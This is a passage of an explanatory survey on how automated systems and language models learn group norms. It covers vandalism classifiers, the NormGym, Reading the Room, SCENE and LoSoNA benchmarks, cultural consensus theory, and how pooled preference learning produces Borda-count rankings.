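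Learning from complaints brings IRON closer to discovering norms than creating them. The simulated moderates objected to spam before any norm existed, so there was already a demand for a norm against it. Real complaints are more ambiguous, because people also complain about things they merely dislike. On a football forum, for example, fans who haven't yet watched the match might complain whenever somebody posts the score. Banning scores would reduce complaints, but most members may think the forum is the place to discuss them and that anyone who wants a surprise should stay away until they have seen the match. If IRON adopted the ban, it would create a norm that contradicts the one those members hold.

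IRON would also write no rule for a norm that members never break, such as one against mocking a player's serious injury. This is sensible for a rule-maker, because a rule that prevents nothing is only a burden, but it is dangerous for an assistant about to join the forum, since the assistant could be the first to break the norm.

The necessity score protects members from one kind of bad rule, the overly broad kind. A ban on all posts would prevent every complaint, so it would be perfectly effective. But most posts that broke it would bother nobody, so its necessity would be low and IRON would discard it.

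### Learning what counts as vandalism

*Ensemble and Incremental Learning for Norm Violation Detection* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2022) starts from a norm that members have already agreed on, Wikipedia's ban on vandalism. People can still disagree about whether a particular edit is vandalism or just a bad edit, and their view can change. The paper therefore treats edits as a stream and updates a classifier as the community's judgements come in, so that the classifier learns which edits the community counts as vandalism.

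Researchers judge the vandalism classifier against members' feedback, which they treat as ground truth. If members say an edit is vandalism, a classifier that disagrees is wrong. Every labeled edit therefore has a right answer, which makes the problem well defined. It also means the classifier can't be more accurate than the feedback it learns from.

Their later *A Multi-Scenario Approach to Continuously Learn and Understand Norm Violations* (2023) handles edits both as rows of numbers and as text, using a pretrained language model for the text. It also tries to explain each decision with a method called integrated gradients. This method gradually changes a blank input into the actual edit and adds up how much each word or number contributes to the classifier's answer along the way. The result could show a new editor which part of an edit looked like vandalism to the classifier, but members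 may give a different reason.

### One edit at a time or in batches

A classifier can update after every labelled edit or after a mini-batch of, say, ten. Updating after every edit lets it react sooner but makes it more sensitive to a single mistaken label and to the order in which labels arrive.

To see why, suppose a simplified learner estimates a 20% probability that an edit adding a link to a fan site is vandalism, and moves this estimate a tenth of the way towards each new label (1 for vandalism, 0 for acceptable). Ten such edits arrive, and members flag one.

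Suppose a learner starts with an estimate of 20% and updates it after each of ten edits, one of which is flagged as vandalism. If the flagged edit comes first, the estimate rises to 28% and then falls to 11% over the next nine edits. If it comes last, the estimate falls to 8% and then rises to 17%. The final estimate therefore depends on the order of the labels. A learner that updates only once, after the whole batch, moves a tenth of the way from 20% towards the batch's vandalism rate of 10%, and ends up at 19% in either case.

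The batch learner's estimate has also barely changed, because it has made one small update instead of ten. A larger step would help it catch up, but it would still have to use its old estimate until the batch is full. Filling the batch may take seconds on a busy site, but it could take weeks in a small community.

### Rare violations

Most edits to Wikipedia are not vandalism. Martin Potthast's *Crowdsourcing a Wikipedia Vandalism Corpus* (2010) describes about 32,000 edits, of which roughly 2,400, or 7%, were vandalism. Machine-learning researchers call this class imbalance, and it makes accuracy, the share of edits a classifier labels correctly, a misleading measure. A classifier that accepted every edit would be 93% accurate on this collection while catching no vandalism.

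Freitas dos Santos and colleagues handle imbalance with an ensemble, a group of classifiers that decide together. In a common version, each classifier trains on all the violations but only a small share of the acceptable edits. If 70 of 1,000 edits are vandalism, thirteen classifiers could each learn from those 70 and a different set of about 72 acceptable edits. Each sample is balanced, so no classifier can do well by accepting everything, and together the classifiers use all the data. They then vote on each new edit.

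But because each classifier trains as if half of all edits were vandalism, the ensemble tends to flag too many acceptable edits. Suppose it catches 90% of the vandalism and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable edits. Out of 1,000 new edits with the same mix, it flags 63 that are vandalism and 93 that are acceptable. Its recall, the share of violations it catches, is 90%, but its precision, the share of flagged edits that really are violations, is only 40%. Its accuracy is 90%, lower than the 93% of the classifier that accepts everything.

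Which of these numbers matters most depends on what happens to flagged edits. The 93 false alarms waste some time if experienced editors review them, but if the program deletes the edits and warns their authors, 93 people are rebuked for something the community allows, and some of them may not come back.

### When the community changes its mind

Concept drift on Wikipedia would mean that members start to call something vandalism that they used to accept, or the reverse. The edits can also change while the community's standards stay the same, for instance when vandals pick up new slang. In both cases the classifier makes more mistakes. One way to tell them apart is to ask members to relabel some of last year's edits. If the new labels differ from the old ones, the community's standards have changed.

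Freitas dos Santos and colleagues replace old training data with new to keep up with changes in what counts as a violation. They report in the 2023 paper that their framework can learn to detect violations despite these changes and even though violations are rare. The difficulty with this approach is deciding how long to keep data before replacing it.

Suppose a wiki receives ten edits a day that add a link to a fan site. Members have always accepted these edits, but from today they count them as vandalism. The learner follows the majority label in its window, the period whose data it keeps.

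With a 30-day window, the new labels outnumber the old ones only after 15 days, when about 150 unwanted links have got through. With a one-day window, the learner adapts by the afternoon, when about five have got through.

The short window has a different problem. Suppose that about once a week somebody falsely reports that a living person has died, which members have always considered vandalism. If the hoaxes arrive at random, a one-day window contains no example about 87% of the time, so the learner has usually forgotten that they are forbidden. A 30-day window lacks an example only about 1% of the time.

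The same window of past edits can be too long for learning one norm and too short for another. A learner could keep violations longer than acceptable edits, since violations are rarer and harder to replace, but it would then adapt slowly when the community relaxes a norm. If members decided to allow links to fan sites, the learner would still be training on old flagged links after it had dropped the acceptable edits from the same period.

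A filter is more likely to forget what it has learned if it works well. If it blocks every false report of a death, people may stop trying to post them, and its training examples of such reports will eventually expire. Savarimuthu and colleagues' agent has a similar weakness, because it deletes a norm when it no longer finds sanctions.

DESMON has the opposite fault, because it calculates a norm's necessity as an average over all the evidence since the norm was created. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and a norm has 1,000 recorded violations, 70% of which drew complaints. If members stop minding altogether, DESMON needs another 556 violations without a complaint before the average drops below 0.45 and it discards the norm. After 10,000 recorded violations, it would need 5,556, so the older a norm is, the longer it takes to repeal. Mendizabal Borda wanted rules that adapt as members' opinions change,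 but the simulated users never changed theirs, so the experiments didn't reveal the problem. IRON uses only its last 100 values, so it would respond much sooner.

### Who gets to label

Every method in this section depends on somebody's judgement that a post or an edit is unacceptable. In the simulations, all moderates judge alike, and their willingness to complain never declines. In a real community, the people who report posts are probably more active, more easily annoyed or more invested in the topic than other members. A classifier trained on their reports learns what they object to, but the other members may disagree. If they do, somebody has to choose a rule for combining the members' judgements.

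Sometimes the labels come from outside the community. For Potthast's collection, more than 700 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, voted on whether edits were vandalism, with at least three workers reviewing each edit. This gives every edit a label, including those that no Wikipedia editor reported. But Wikipedia's policy defines vandalism as a deliberate attempt to damage the encyclopedia, and an outsider who sees one edit may find it hard to tell malice from clumsiness. An editor who knows the article and the author's other edits has a better chance. The votes measure what outsiders consider vandalism rather than the community's norm, though the two may be close.

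Experienced editors have biases too. In a dispute over an article, each side has a reason to call the other's changes vandalism. If training treats every report as correct, whichever side reports more edits will shift what the classifier labels as vandalism in its favour.

The classifier's own decisions also affect which labels it gets. If it deletes an edit before anyone has seen it, no member can object. The classifier then receives corrections for the vandalism it missed but not for the acceptable edits it deleted, so it tends to become stricter over time. Finding those mistakes would require letting some suspicious edits through or having members review a sample of the deleted ones.

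## Language models as newcomers who must work out hidden norms

Whereas a classifier for Wikipedia edits learns one norm from thousands of labelled examples, an assistant that joins a new team has to learn many norms from a few unlabelled ones. This requires what Gillian Hadfield and other researchers call normative competence, the ability to detect what a group enforces, work out which behaviour caused a sanction, and adjust. Four 2026 benchmarks from two research groups test whether language models have this ability. Hadfield co-wrote two of them, and a company called Humalike produced the other two.

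### Why the tests use arbitrary norms

If a test asks whether guests should thank their host, a model can answer correctly because its training data contain many remarks about thanking hosts. The answer doesn't show whether the model could learn a norm it had never encountered. *NormGym* therefore uses norms that nobody would guess, such as a rule that people may move only on even-numbered turns. The norms in *Reading the Room* include writing "drendal" instead of "and".

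The two Humalike benchmarks simulate group chats with more ordinary norms, so they need other precautions. *SCENE* pairs each norm with its opposite. For example, one group acknowledges a useful link with only an emoji, while another expects a written reply, so a model that always writes a polite sentence passes only in the second. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) excludes every scenario in which an ordinary model followed the norm without having seen anyone else do so.

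Arbitrary norms also make a test harder than learning the norms of most workplaces. There, a new employee or an assistant can sensibly use prior knowledge to guess some norms, such as that colleagues dislike messages in capital letters. The scores below therefore measure how well a model learns norms it can't guess, not what share of a real team's norms it would get right.

### Fifty norms in a simulated café

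In *NormGym*, the newcomer enters a café drawn as a grid, along with five to nine other agents. It has to reach a place such as the counter or a chair and then leave, moving one square or waiting at each step. The newcomer can break the norm, but a red cross appears for one step on any agent that does so. It earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 0.1 points per step, 5 per collision and 20 per violation, so a single violation cancels the reward for reaching both goals.

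The 50 norms belong to four families:

| Family | Norms | What decides whether a move is allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where the agent goes | Nobody may leave by the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when it moves | Wait a turn after every move |
| Coordination | 16 | Where the others are standing | Queue for the counter in a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | How the group shares doors, seats and space | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right |

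The newcomer, which is the model under test, has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step, it chooses an action and writes down its current belief about the norm, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Every learning run includes at least one agent that ignores the norm, so the newcomer always has some sanctions to observe.

After 200 steps the researchers freeze the model's last belief, which it can still consult but no longer revise. The model then plays three new episodes in the café and three in a different place, such as a library or a bank. Because the belief is frozen, corrections during the test can't make up for a norm the model failed to learn. The researchers also arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. For example, if nobody may leave by the bottom door, the newcomer has to sit near that door first.

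Joint success is the share of episodes in which the newcomer reaches both goals without a single violation:

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | In a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller open models scored 4% or less. Claude Opus 5, the best model, reached 95.7% of its goals in the café, so the task itself wasn't its main obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores show that it can follow nearly all the norms once somebody states them, so about 47 points of its shortfall come from failing to work them out.

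Results differed widely between families, which the overall ranking does not show. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of the queueing episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 20.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 48.5% of the allocation episodes and Claude Opus 5 in 30.3%.

The human figure is based on only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm. If every attempt had an even chance of success, the best of four would succeed about 94% of the time. The researchers wanted only to show that people can solve the tasks, and the figure does show that. It doesn't show that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5, which had only one attempt at each norm.

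The researchers also trained a conventional reinforcement learning agent on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties, one version reached every goal in the café but ignored the norm. With penalties, it learned that moving was risky but not which moves were penalized. It reached 10.7% of its goals, and in about a fifth of the episodes it did nothing but wait.

### Learning from one's own violations

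The models wrote down their beliefs at every step, so the researchers could trace what changed those beliefs. They had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each belief with the true norm and score it from 1 to 7. Human reviewers checked 300 of the scores and agreed with 70% of them. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned for it.

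A model's beliefs improved most after it violated a norm itself, less after it saw another agent violate one, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from a different social group, which would forbid a lot of ordinary movement on a map of 11 by 15 squares. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none received a red cross. Every violation in this world brings a sanction, so one such move was enough to disprove the rule. The model kept its belief until step 96, when it received a penalty itself.

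The Bayesian newcomer in the simulated orchards, by contrast, was good at learning from compliance, because its designers built in a formula that treated every compliant act as evidence. A language model has to infer without such a formula that an uneventful move is informative.

The design of the test may exaggerate the difference. According to the appendix to *NormGym*, the model's memory covers the last ten steps, including whether the newcomer itself was sanctioned, and keeps up to five of the newcomer's older sanctions. Another agent's sanction appears only as a cross in the picture, for one step. The model therefore has more chances to learn from its own violations than from other agents' violations. This can't fully explain the 173 moves, though, since about three of them were visible at every step.

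The final beliefs also contained many rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 often wrote down four or more rules for a single norm. Of all the rules it listed, 43% were spurious and another 29% only repeated its instructions. For one queueing norm, it described the shape of the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several forbidden areas. Such errors barely lower joint success, because a newcomer that needlessly avoids a corner can still reach its goals without breaking the real norm.

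### Whether training helps

The researchers then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They compared four kinds of training:

- picking the true norm from a list, given a record of what had happened
- choosing a permissible and efficient move
- judging whether another agent's proposed move would break the norm
- choosing moves and judging them, in equal shares

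The model improved a lot at the exercises, even with norms it hadn't trained on. For example, its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 79.9% at judging moves and from 26.0% to 55.7% at choosing them. Little of this improvement carried over when it had to learn a norm by taking part. The untrained model's joint success was 0.0%, and the best result, from training on both choosing and judging, was 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes (three for each of 17 norms).

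Even this may overstate how much the training helps in general. The researchers trained a separate version for each family, so a model that faced a new queueing norm had already practised on 11 others. After training, the models still hardly revised their beliefs when they watched other agents, possibly because the researchers rewarded only their choices and judgements, not the beliefs they wrote down along the way. The experiment also provides little evidence about larger models, which may gain more from the same training.

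### A debate with an unstated condition of entry

*Reading the Room* uses exclusion as the sanction. A newcomer and two established members, all language models, discuss difficult multiple-choice exam questions. The members share their answers and reasoning if the newcomer's message follows the hidden norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The newcomer, Gemma 3 4B, is a small model that answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning, so it can benefit from learning the norm.

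There are 48 norms. Some require a symbol or an emoji, some a set phrase at the beginning or end, and some a made-up word or an exact number of repetitions. The newcomer goes through 50 questions with several rounds of discussion each. It mostly watches at first and participates more as the questions go on.

With only a memory of its last ten debates, the newcomer's accuracy stayed below 30%, and even a version powered by Claude Sonnet rarely followed the norm. The transcripts in its memory showed the norm, because every message between members followed it. But its instructions never mentioned a norm. They were to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others avoided it, which suggests that the problem is tone rather than a missing dagger symbol.

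The researchers then added a separate component, a "normative module", that edits the newcomer's message before the members see it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the patterns in sample transcripts, without ever stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first summarises the norm in a sentence or two and then applies the summary.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each member believes the norm to be, and combines the estimates into one guess.
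- Contrastive compares the members' messages with those of the newcomer that met with silence.

All four methods can help, but their results vary. Direct Edit was the most reliable, and its messages followed the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. If a model summarises the norm wrongly in the first step, the second step applies that mistake.

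Results also varied by type of norm. Modules scored 61% on norms that only required inserting something, but 17% on norms that required using a word an exact number of times. They may have failed at the counting norms because they miscounted, even when they had learned the rule. Some differences are hard to explain. Direct Edit on Qwen3 8B began messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when that was the required word. A module that had learned the general idea of a required opening word would use both at similar rates.

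The Contrastive module had an additional disadvantage because its editing instructions allowed only plain text with no special characters, while 16 of the 48 norms require a symbol or an emoji. Some of its complete failures may therefore come from following those instructions.

### Copying habits along with the norm

In another experiment, the researchers gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. For example, the group's norm might be to include a lightning bolt, while one member also likes stars and another keeps using the word "velmish". A competent newcomer would adopt the lightning bolt and ignore these individual habits.

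The modules copied both the norm and the habits. Modules that followed the norm more reliably also copied the habits more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. One Theory of Mind module inferred that every response must contain the lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". A Contrastive module described only the "velmish" habit and missed the norm, which was a star.

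Psychologists call the copying of pointless actions over-imitation, and children do it too. They often copy an adult's odd gesture because they suspect it is a norm, but in an earlier experiment, preschoolers copied fewer such gestures when copying had a downside. The researchers therefore gave copying a downside for the newcomer as well, by limiting its messages to 200 words and giving the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. The newcomer and its module both knew about the limit. Nearly all the modules then did much worse, both at the exam questions and at following the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, both measures fell by more than half. The researchers infer that the modules kept copying until they had no words left for anything else.

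The designs explain some of this copying. Direct Edit's only instruction is to match the patterns in the transcripts, and the sonnet form is one of those patterns. Infer + Edit receives only messages that complied, so it has no sanctions to compare them with. Contrastive and Theory of Mind use sanctions, and they copied somewhat less.

But the newcomer can't tell the norm from the habits through sanctions on itself alone. A message that met with silence usually lacked the lightning bolt, the star and "velmish". Once the newcomer includes all three, the members answer, and it has no reason to find out which one mattered. It would have to leave out one at a time and see whether the members still replied. It could also learn from noticing that a member who never uses "velmish" still gets replies, but this requires watching how members treat each other, which the models in the café did poorly.

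### Two tests in group chats

In *SCENE*, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the three or four other members of the chat. When the newcomer breaks a norm, they respond with one of six sanctions, from a direct rebuke to silence. Six models each played the newcomer in 1,000 short episodes.

The benchmark measures how often a model "repairs" its mistake within three turns of a sanction. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 84.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79.7%. The four open models ranged from 57.6% (Mistral Medium 3.1) to 71.9% (Gemma 3 27B). Models repaired their mistakes after 80.4% of direct rebukes, but after only 61.4% of sanctions in which members mockingly imitated the newcomer's message. This comparison is rough because members used the type of sanction the scenario called for in only about 72% of the episodes with a breach.

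A repair can be a change of behaviour or an apology. Assistants apologise readily, so a high repair rate shows that a model detected the displeasure, but not necessarily that it worked out the norm.

A second measure, which comes closer to measuring learning, is the correlation between how many examples of the norm a model had seen before its first breach and how many breaches it committed afterwards. The correlation was −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7, −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and close to zero for the others. Easy norms could produce a negative correlation without any learning, because a model would break them late and rarely. But they should have done so in the weaker models too, so the two stronger ones probably made some use of the examples.

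Comparing opposing norms showed how much the models rely on their default style. Across all six models, compliance was 99.3% in groups that used first names and informal address, and 64.3% in groups that expected formality. Compliance was also higher when the norm called for full answers (91.3%) than for short ones (81.7%).

Winiarek and colleagues use no sanctions at all. The model reads a chat of about 27 messages, in which two or three demonstrate a norm, and then writes a single reply. In one group, members answer yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". In another, they greet bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm. There are 38 scenarios, and a model passes if at least two of its three attempts follow the norm. The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with one that mentioned that the conversation might contain a repeated local pattern or norm:

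| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

With so few scenarios, small differences such as GPT-5.5's gain of one scenario mean little. The gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are too large to dismiss, and neither model failed a scenario it had passed before. The hint doesn't say what the norm is, so these two could evidently infer most of the norms from two or three examples. Under the ordinary prompt, they mostly didn't treat the examples as relevant to their own reply. A prompt that asked models to fit in with the group's tone and habits, without mentioning norms, made no difference on average.

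Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the replies, which might have biased the scores in its favour. Winiarek and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the replies again and found the same overall pattern. Human judgments of 100 replies matched Gemini's on 85, and Gemini's were stricter overall.

### Copying too much and too little

A test in *NormGym* seems to show that models can tell a norm from a habit, whereas the debate study suggests that they can't. The test used eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. It never mistook the habit for the norm, although under one of the other two norms it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way.

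The models may account for part of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the models inside the debate modules, and the researchers tested it only on norms it had already mastered. It also had clearer feedback, since a red cross in the café marks one move by one agent, whereas "No response." rejects a whole message without indicating which part was wrong.

The two studies also measure different things: how often the newcomer copied a habit in the debate, and joint success in the café. Copying a habit need not affect joint success. For example, a newcomer that pauses after every move takes longer to reach the door but usually breaks no norm on the way. The café test therefore shows that habits seldom stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from learning the norm, but the model may still have copied them.

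In the group chats, most models copied too little, which complicates this further. Winiarek and colleagues count it as a failure if a model doesn't adopt what two or three members have done, although without sanctions we can't tell from the chat whether those members were following a norm or a habit. Copying them could pass this test but count as over-imitation in the debate. The models' behaviour seems to depend heavily on what they are instructed to look for. Under an ordinary prompt they mostly reply in their usual style, while modules instructed to find a pattern adopt almost any pattern they find.

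A hint is not always enough, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned well from examples in the chats, but in the café it reached only 24.0% and failed every episode with a procedure norm. It had a hint there too, because it had to write down a guess about the norm at every step, so the difference more likely lies in the evidence. A chat fits into a single prompt, and its norms concern wording, which language models know best. In the café, the model has to recognise the shape of a queue or a rhythm of moves and pauses from lists of positions, with a memory of ten steps. An assistant in a workplace chat mostly deals with text, but it would also need to notice patterns of timing, such as how long colleagues wait before they chase an unanswered question.

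### Groups that never let anything pass

Simulated groups are more consistent than real ones. The agents in the café follow a route-planning program, and those in the debate and *SCENE* are language models instructed to uphold the norm. They don't get tired of correcting a newcomer or make exceptions for friends. Each simulated group also has one hidden norm to find, while a real team has many, some of which conflict.

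Sanctions in these tests are also more dependable than those from real colleagues, who often say nothing or complain later to someone else. Every violation in the café immediately gets a red cross, and every violation in the debate gets the same refusal. In *SCENE*, members sanctioned the newcomer in some way in over 99% of the episodes in which it broke the norm.

What a newcomer should conclude from silence depends on how often the group punishes violations. The 173 unpunished moves disproved GPT-5.6 Sol's imaginary rule because sanctions in the café are certain. If a group rebuked only one violation in ten, 173 unpunished moves would still be overwhelming evidence against the rule. If it rebuked one in 100, all 173 moves would go unrebuked about 18% of the time even if the rule were real (0.99¹⁷³ ≈ 0.18). An assistant in such a group would need to estimate how often people object before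 it could learn much from silence.

The norms also don't change during any of the four tests. In the café, a model that has found the norm after 50 steps can ignore later evidence without doing worse. If the members changed their norm at step 100, a model that hardly revises its beliefs except after its own violations would probably have to break the new norm to detect the change.

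## When members of the group disagree

Every group in the café and the simulated chats had a norm to find, but a real group may have two rival norms or none. A learner that assumes a single norm won't notice this, as in the example of the evenly split group in the ultimatum game. An assistant therefore needs a way to check whether one norm could explain the members' answers.

### Finding the answer key and grading the members

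Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder published in 1986, provides such a check. Researchers ask members of a group the same questions without knowing the right answers or which members know them. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, compare the method to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it. Members who more often agree with the others get higher grades, and their answers count for more in the key.

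The simplest version uses yes-or-no questions. Each member knows the group's answer with some probability, called competence, and otherwise guesses by tossing a coin. Two members agree whenever both know the answer, and half the time otherwise, so:

agreement = (1 + competence of the first × competence of the second) / 2

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl answer questions about what the assistant may do. Ana and Ben agree on 86% of them, Ana and Carl on 72.5%, and Ben and Carl on 70%. (These figures, like those in the later examples about the team, are invented.) The formula converts each rate into the product of that pair's competences, giving 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. We can then calculate each person's competence without an answer key. Ana's competence squared is 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Ben's is 0.8 and Carl's is 0.5.

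The same formula shows when there is more than one key. Suppose engineers and managers have different norms that coincide on half the questions. An engineer and a manager will then agree about half the time. If there were only one key, the product of their competences would be zero, so one of them would know nothing about the group's norms. But both agree well with their own colleagues, which they couldn't do with a competence of zero, so there must be more than one key.

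If the two norms differ on only a few questions, the check can easily miss that there are two. The learner then treats the minority's answers as mistakes, lowers its estimate of those members' competence, and gives their answers less weight in the key. The method can't distinguish someone who doesn't know the majority's norm from someone who knows it and rejects it.

Later versions allow several keys and assign each member to one. Gürkan and Suchow's version also works out the number of keys from the data. It represents each question with features from a pretrained neural network, so it can predict a subgroup's answer to a question nobody has asked yet. They tested it on judgements about risks, healthy food, leadership, faces and humour, and report that it predicted the degree of consensus better than earlier methods. Each member still gets only one key, so neither key fits someone who shares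 the engineers' norm about drafts and the managers' norm about summaries.

### A forum that enforces its ratings

*Learning and enforcing a cultural consensus in online communities* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2022) applied the theory to r/truerateme, a Reddit forum whose members rate the attractiveness of faces from 0 to 10. The forum defines what the numbers mean, and moderators warn people who rate too high or too low. The data contained 173,331 ratings by 16,718 users.

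The model assumes that each face has one consensus rating and that a member's competence rises with practice until it levels off. It also uses two kinds of sanction as evidence, votes from other members and warnings from moderators. Moderators commented on at most about 17% of ratings, even when the error was large, so a rater who heard nothing couldn't conclude much. The fitted effect of votes seems too strong to take literally, since it implies that only about 4% of voters would approve of a rating half a point from the consensus.

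Experienced members rated closer to the consensus, but Gürkan and Suchow couldn't tell whether people had learned the norm or those who disagreed had left. Members who were close to the consensus from the start tended to stay longer. An assistant that joined such a forum late would find a lot of agreement and have no record of what the people who left had thought.

On r/rateme, a similar forum that doesn't enforce a scale, ratings didn't converge as members gained experience. Gürkan and Suchow fitted their model only to the first forum, because its strict enforcement led them to expect a consensus. Fitting it to both would have been a better test of whether the method can detect that a group has no consensus.

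### What happens when a learner pools everyone's answers

Most preference tuning trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what such a model learns when people disagree. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's answer but isn't among the model's inputs, which usually includes who the person is.

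Suppose the assistant can post its summary of a discussion in the main channel, in a thread, or not at all. In this group, 60% of members prefer the channel, then the thread, then no summary. The other 40% prefer the thread, then no summary, then the channel.

The reward model gives each option a score r and predicts that a person prefers option a to option b with this probability:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b))

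Training adjusts the scores until each option's predicted chances of beating the others add up to the same total as the observed rates at which it was preferred to them. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the scores rank the options in the same order as the observed totals. The channel's total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, because 60% prefer it to each alternative. The thread's total is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and the total for no summary is 0.4 + 0 = 0.4.

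These totals are the options' Borda scores, named after a voting rule that, with three options, gives two points to each voter's first choice and one to their second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that learning from pooled comparisons always ranks options by Borda score, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. The thread therefore wins, although a majority prefers the channel to either alternative. The fitted model predicts that 58% of members prefer the thread to the channel, but 60% actually prefer the channel.

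The thread may well be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developers never decided to use a rule that favours compromises, and the result depends on which options they compare. If nobody had asked about leaving out the summary, the channel would have won 60 to 40. An assistant that learns while it serves people doesn't try random pairs, so its choices about what to try can also change which option wins.

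Pooling also gives more weight to people who interact with the assistant more often. If the 40% do so three times as often as the others, they supply two thirds of the data (120 of every 180 interactions).

| Borda scores | Channel | Thread | No summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers equally often | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| The minority answers three times as often | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| The majority pretends to like the thread least | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

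The minority's extra answers leave the majority's favourite tied for last place. Developers can correct this by giving each member the same total weight, if they know who gave which answer. Equal weights don't help members who never answer. Frequent users may deserve some extra weight because the assistant's behaviour affects them more, but then the developers should decide how much.

People can also gain under a Borda count by misreporting what they want, as the last row of the table shows. In that row, the majority gets its way by ranking the thread below no summary at all. A few annoyed colleagues might do this without any plan, but organised misuse of feedback is a larger problem for public products.

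Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from families with high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If the information is worth 10 to each of the 20% who need it and −1 to each of the others, whom it annoys, its average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of comparisons favor answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because people give the same answer whether they care a little or a lot.

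Their remedy is for the reward model to predict a range of scores for each option. They then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the options, with the rest coming from hidden context. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. r² was 0.89 and 0.77 for the two parts and 0.53 for the mixture. Another version of the method gave 0.63 and 0.53 for the parts and 0.41 for the mixture. In both versions, r² was lower when the raters had different aims, but a value of 0.53 could indicate a mixture in one version and a single aim in the other.

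Developers can also take a cautious approach and judge each option by the low end of its range. The standard reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The best cautious version did so on 13%, but was slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. In the team, a cautious assistant would avoid posting in the channel, because 40% of the members like that least.

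### Sorting members by what they want

If members disagree, the assistant could learn a separate reward model for each cluster of similar members. It can find the clusters during training. It starts with several reward models, assigns each member to the model that best predicts that member's choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned members, and repeats the assignment and retraining. For example, if one model gives each of a member's ten choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.4, the ten choices together are about 270 times more likely under the first model.

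The evidence for this is thin so far. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used 21 paid workers' comparisons of text summaries. They learned a numerical profile of each worker and then split the workers into two clusters. A single reward model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, while separate models for the two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. Guessing would get 50%, so none of the models had learned much about the workers' preferences. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary.

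In *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023) propose tailoring the assistant to individuals with the technique that online shops use to recommend products. The assistant finds people whose known preferences resemble a user's and uses their answers to predict the user's unknown preferences. It treats an action as prohibited for that user if the prediction is strongly negative, and as required if it is strongly positive. It makes no rule if the prediction is close to neutral or rests on too little evidence, and in sensitive situations it asks the user.

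This would spare users many questions, which they tend to click through. Serramia and colleagues cite a study in which users ignored cookie banners 70% of the time. But they haven't tested their own proposal. They call the predictions norms, although each concerns one person's preferences. They suggest repeating the predictions periodically to detect changes. The assistant might then change how it treats someone because similar users have changed their minds, even if that person hasn't.

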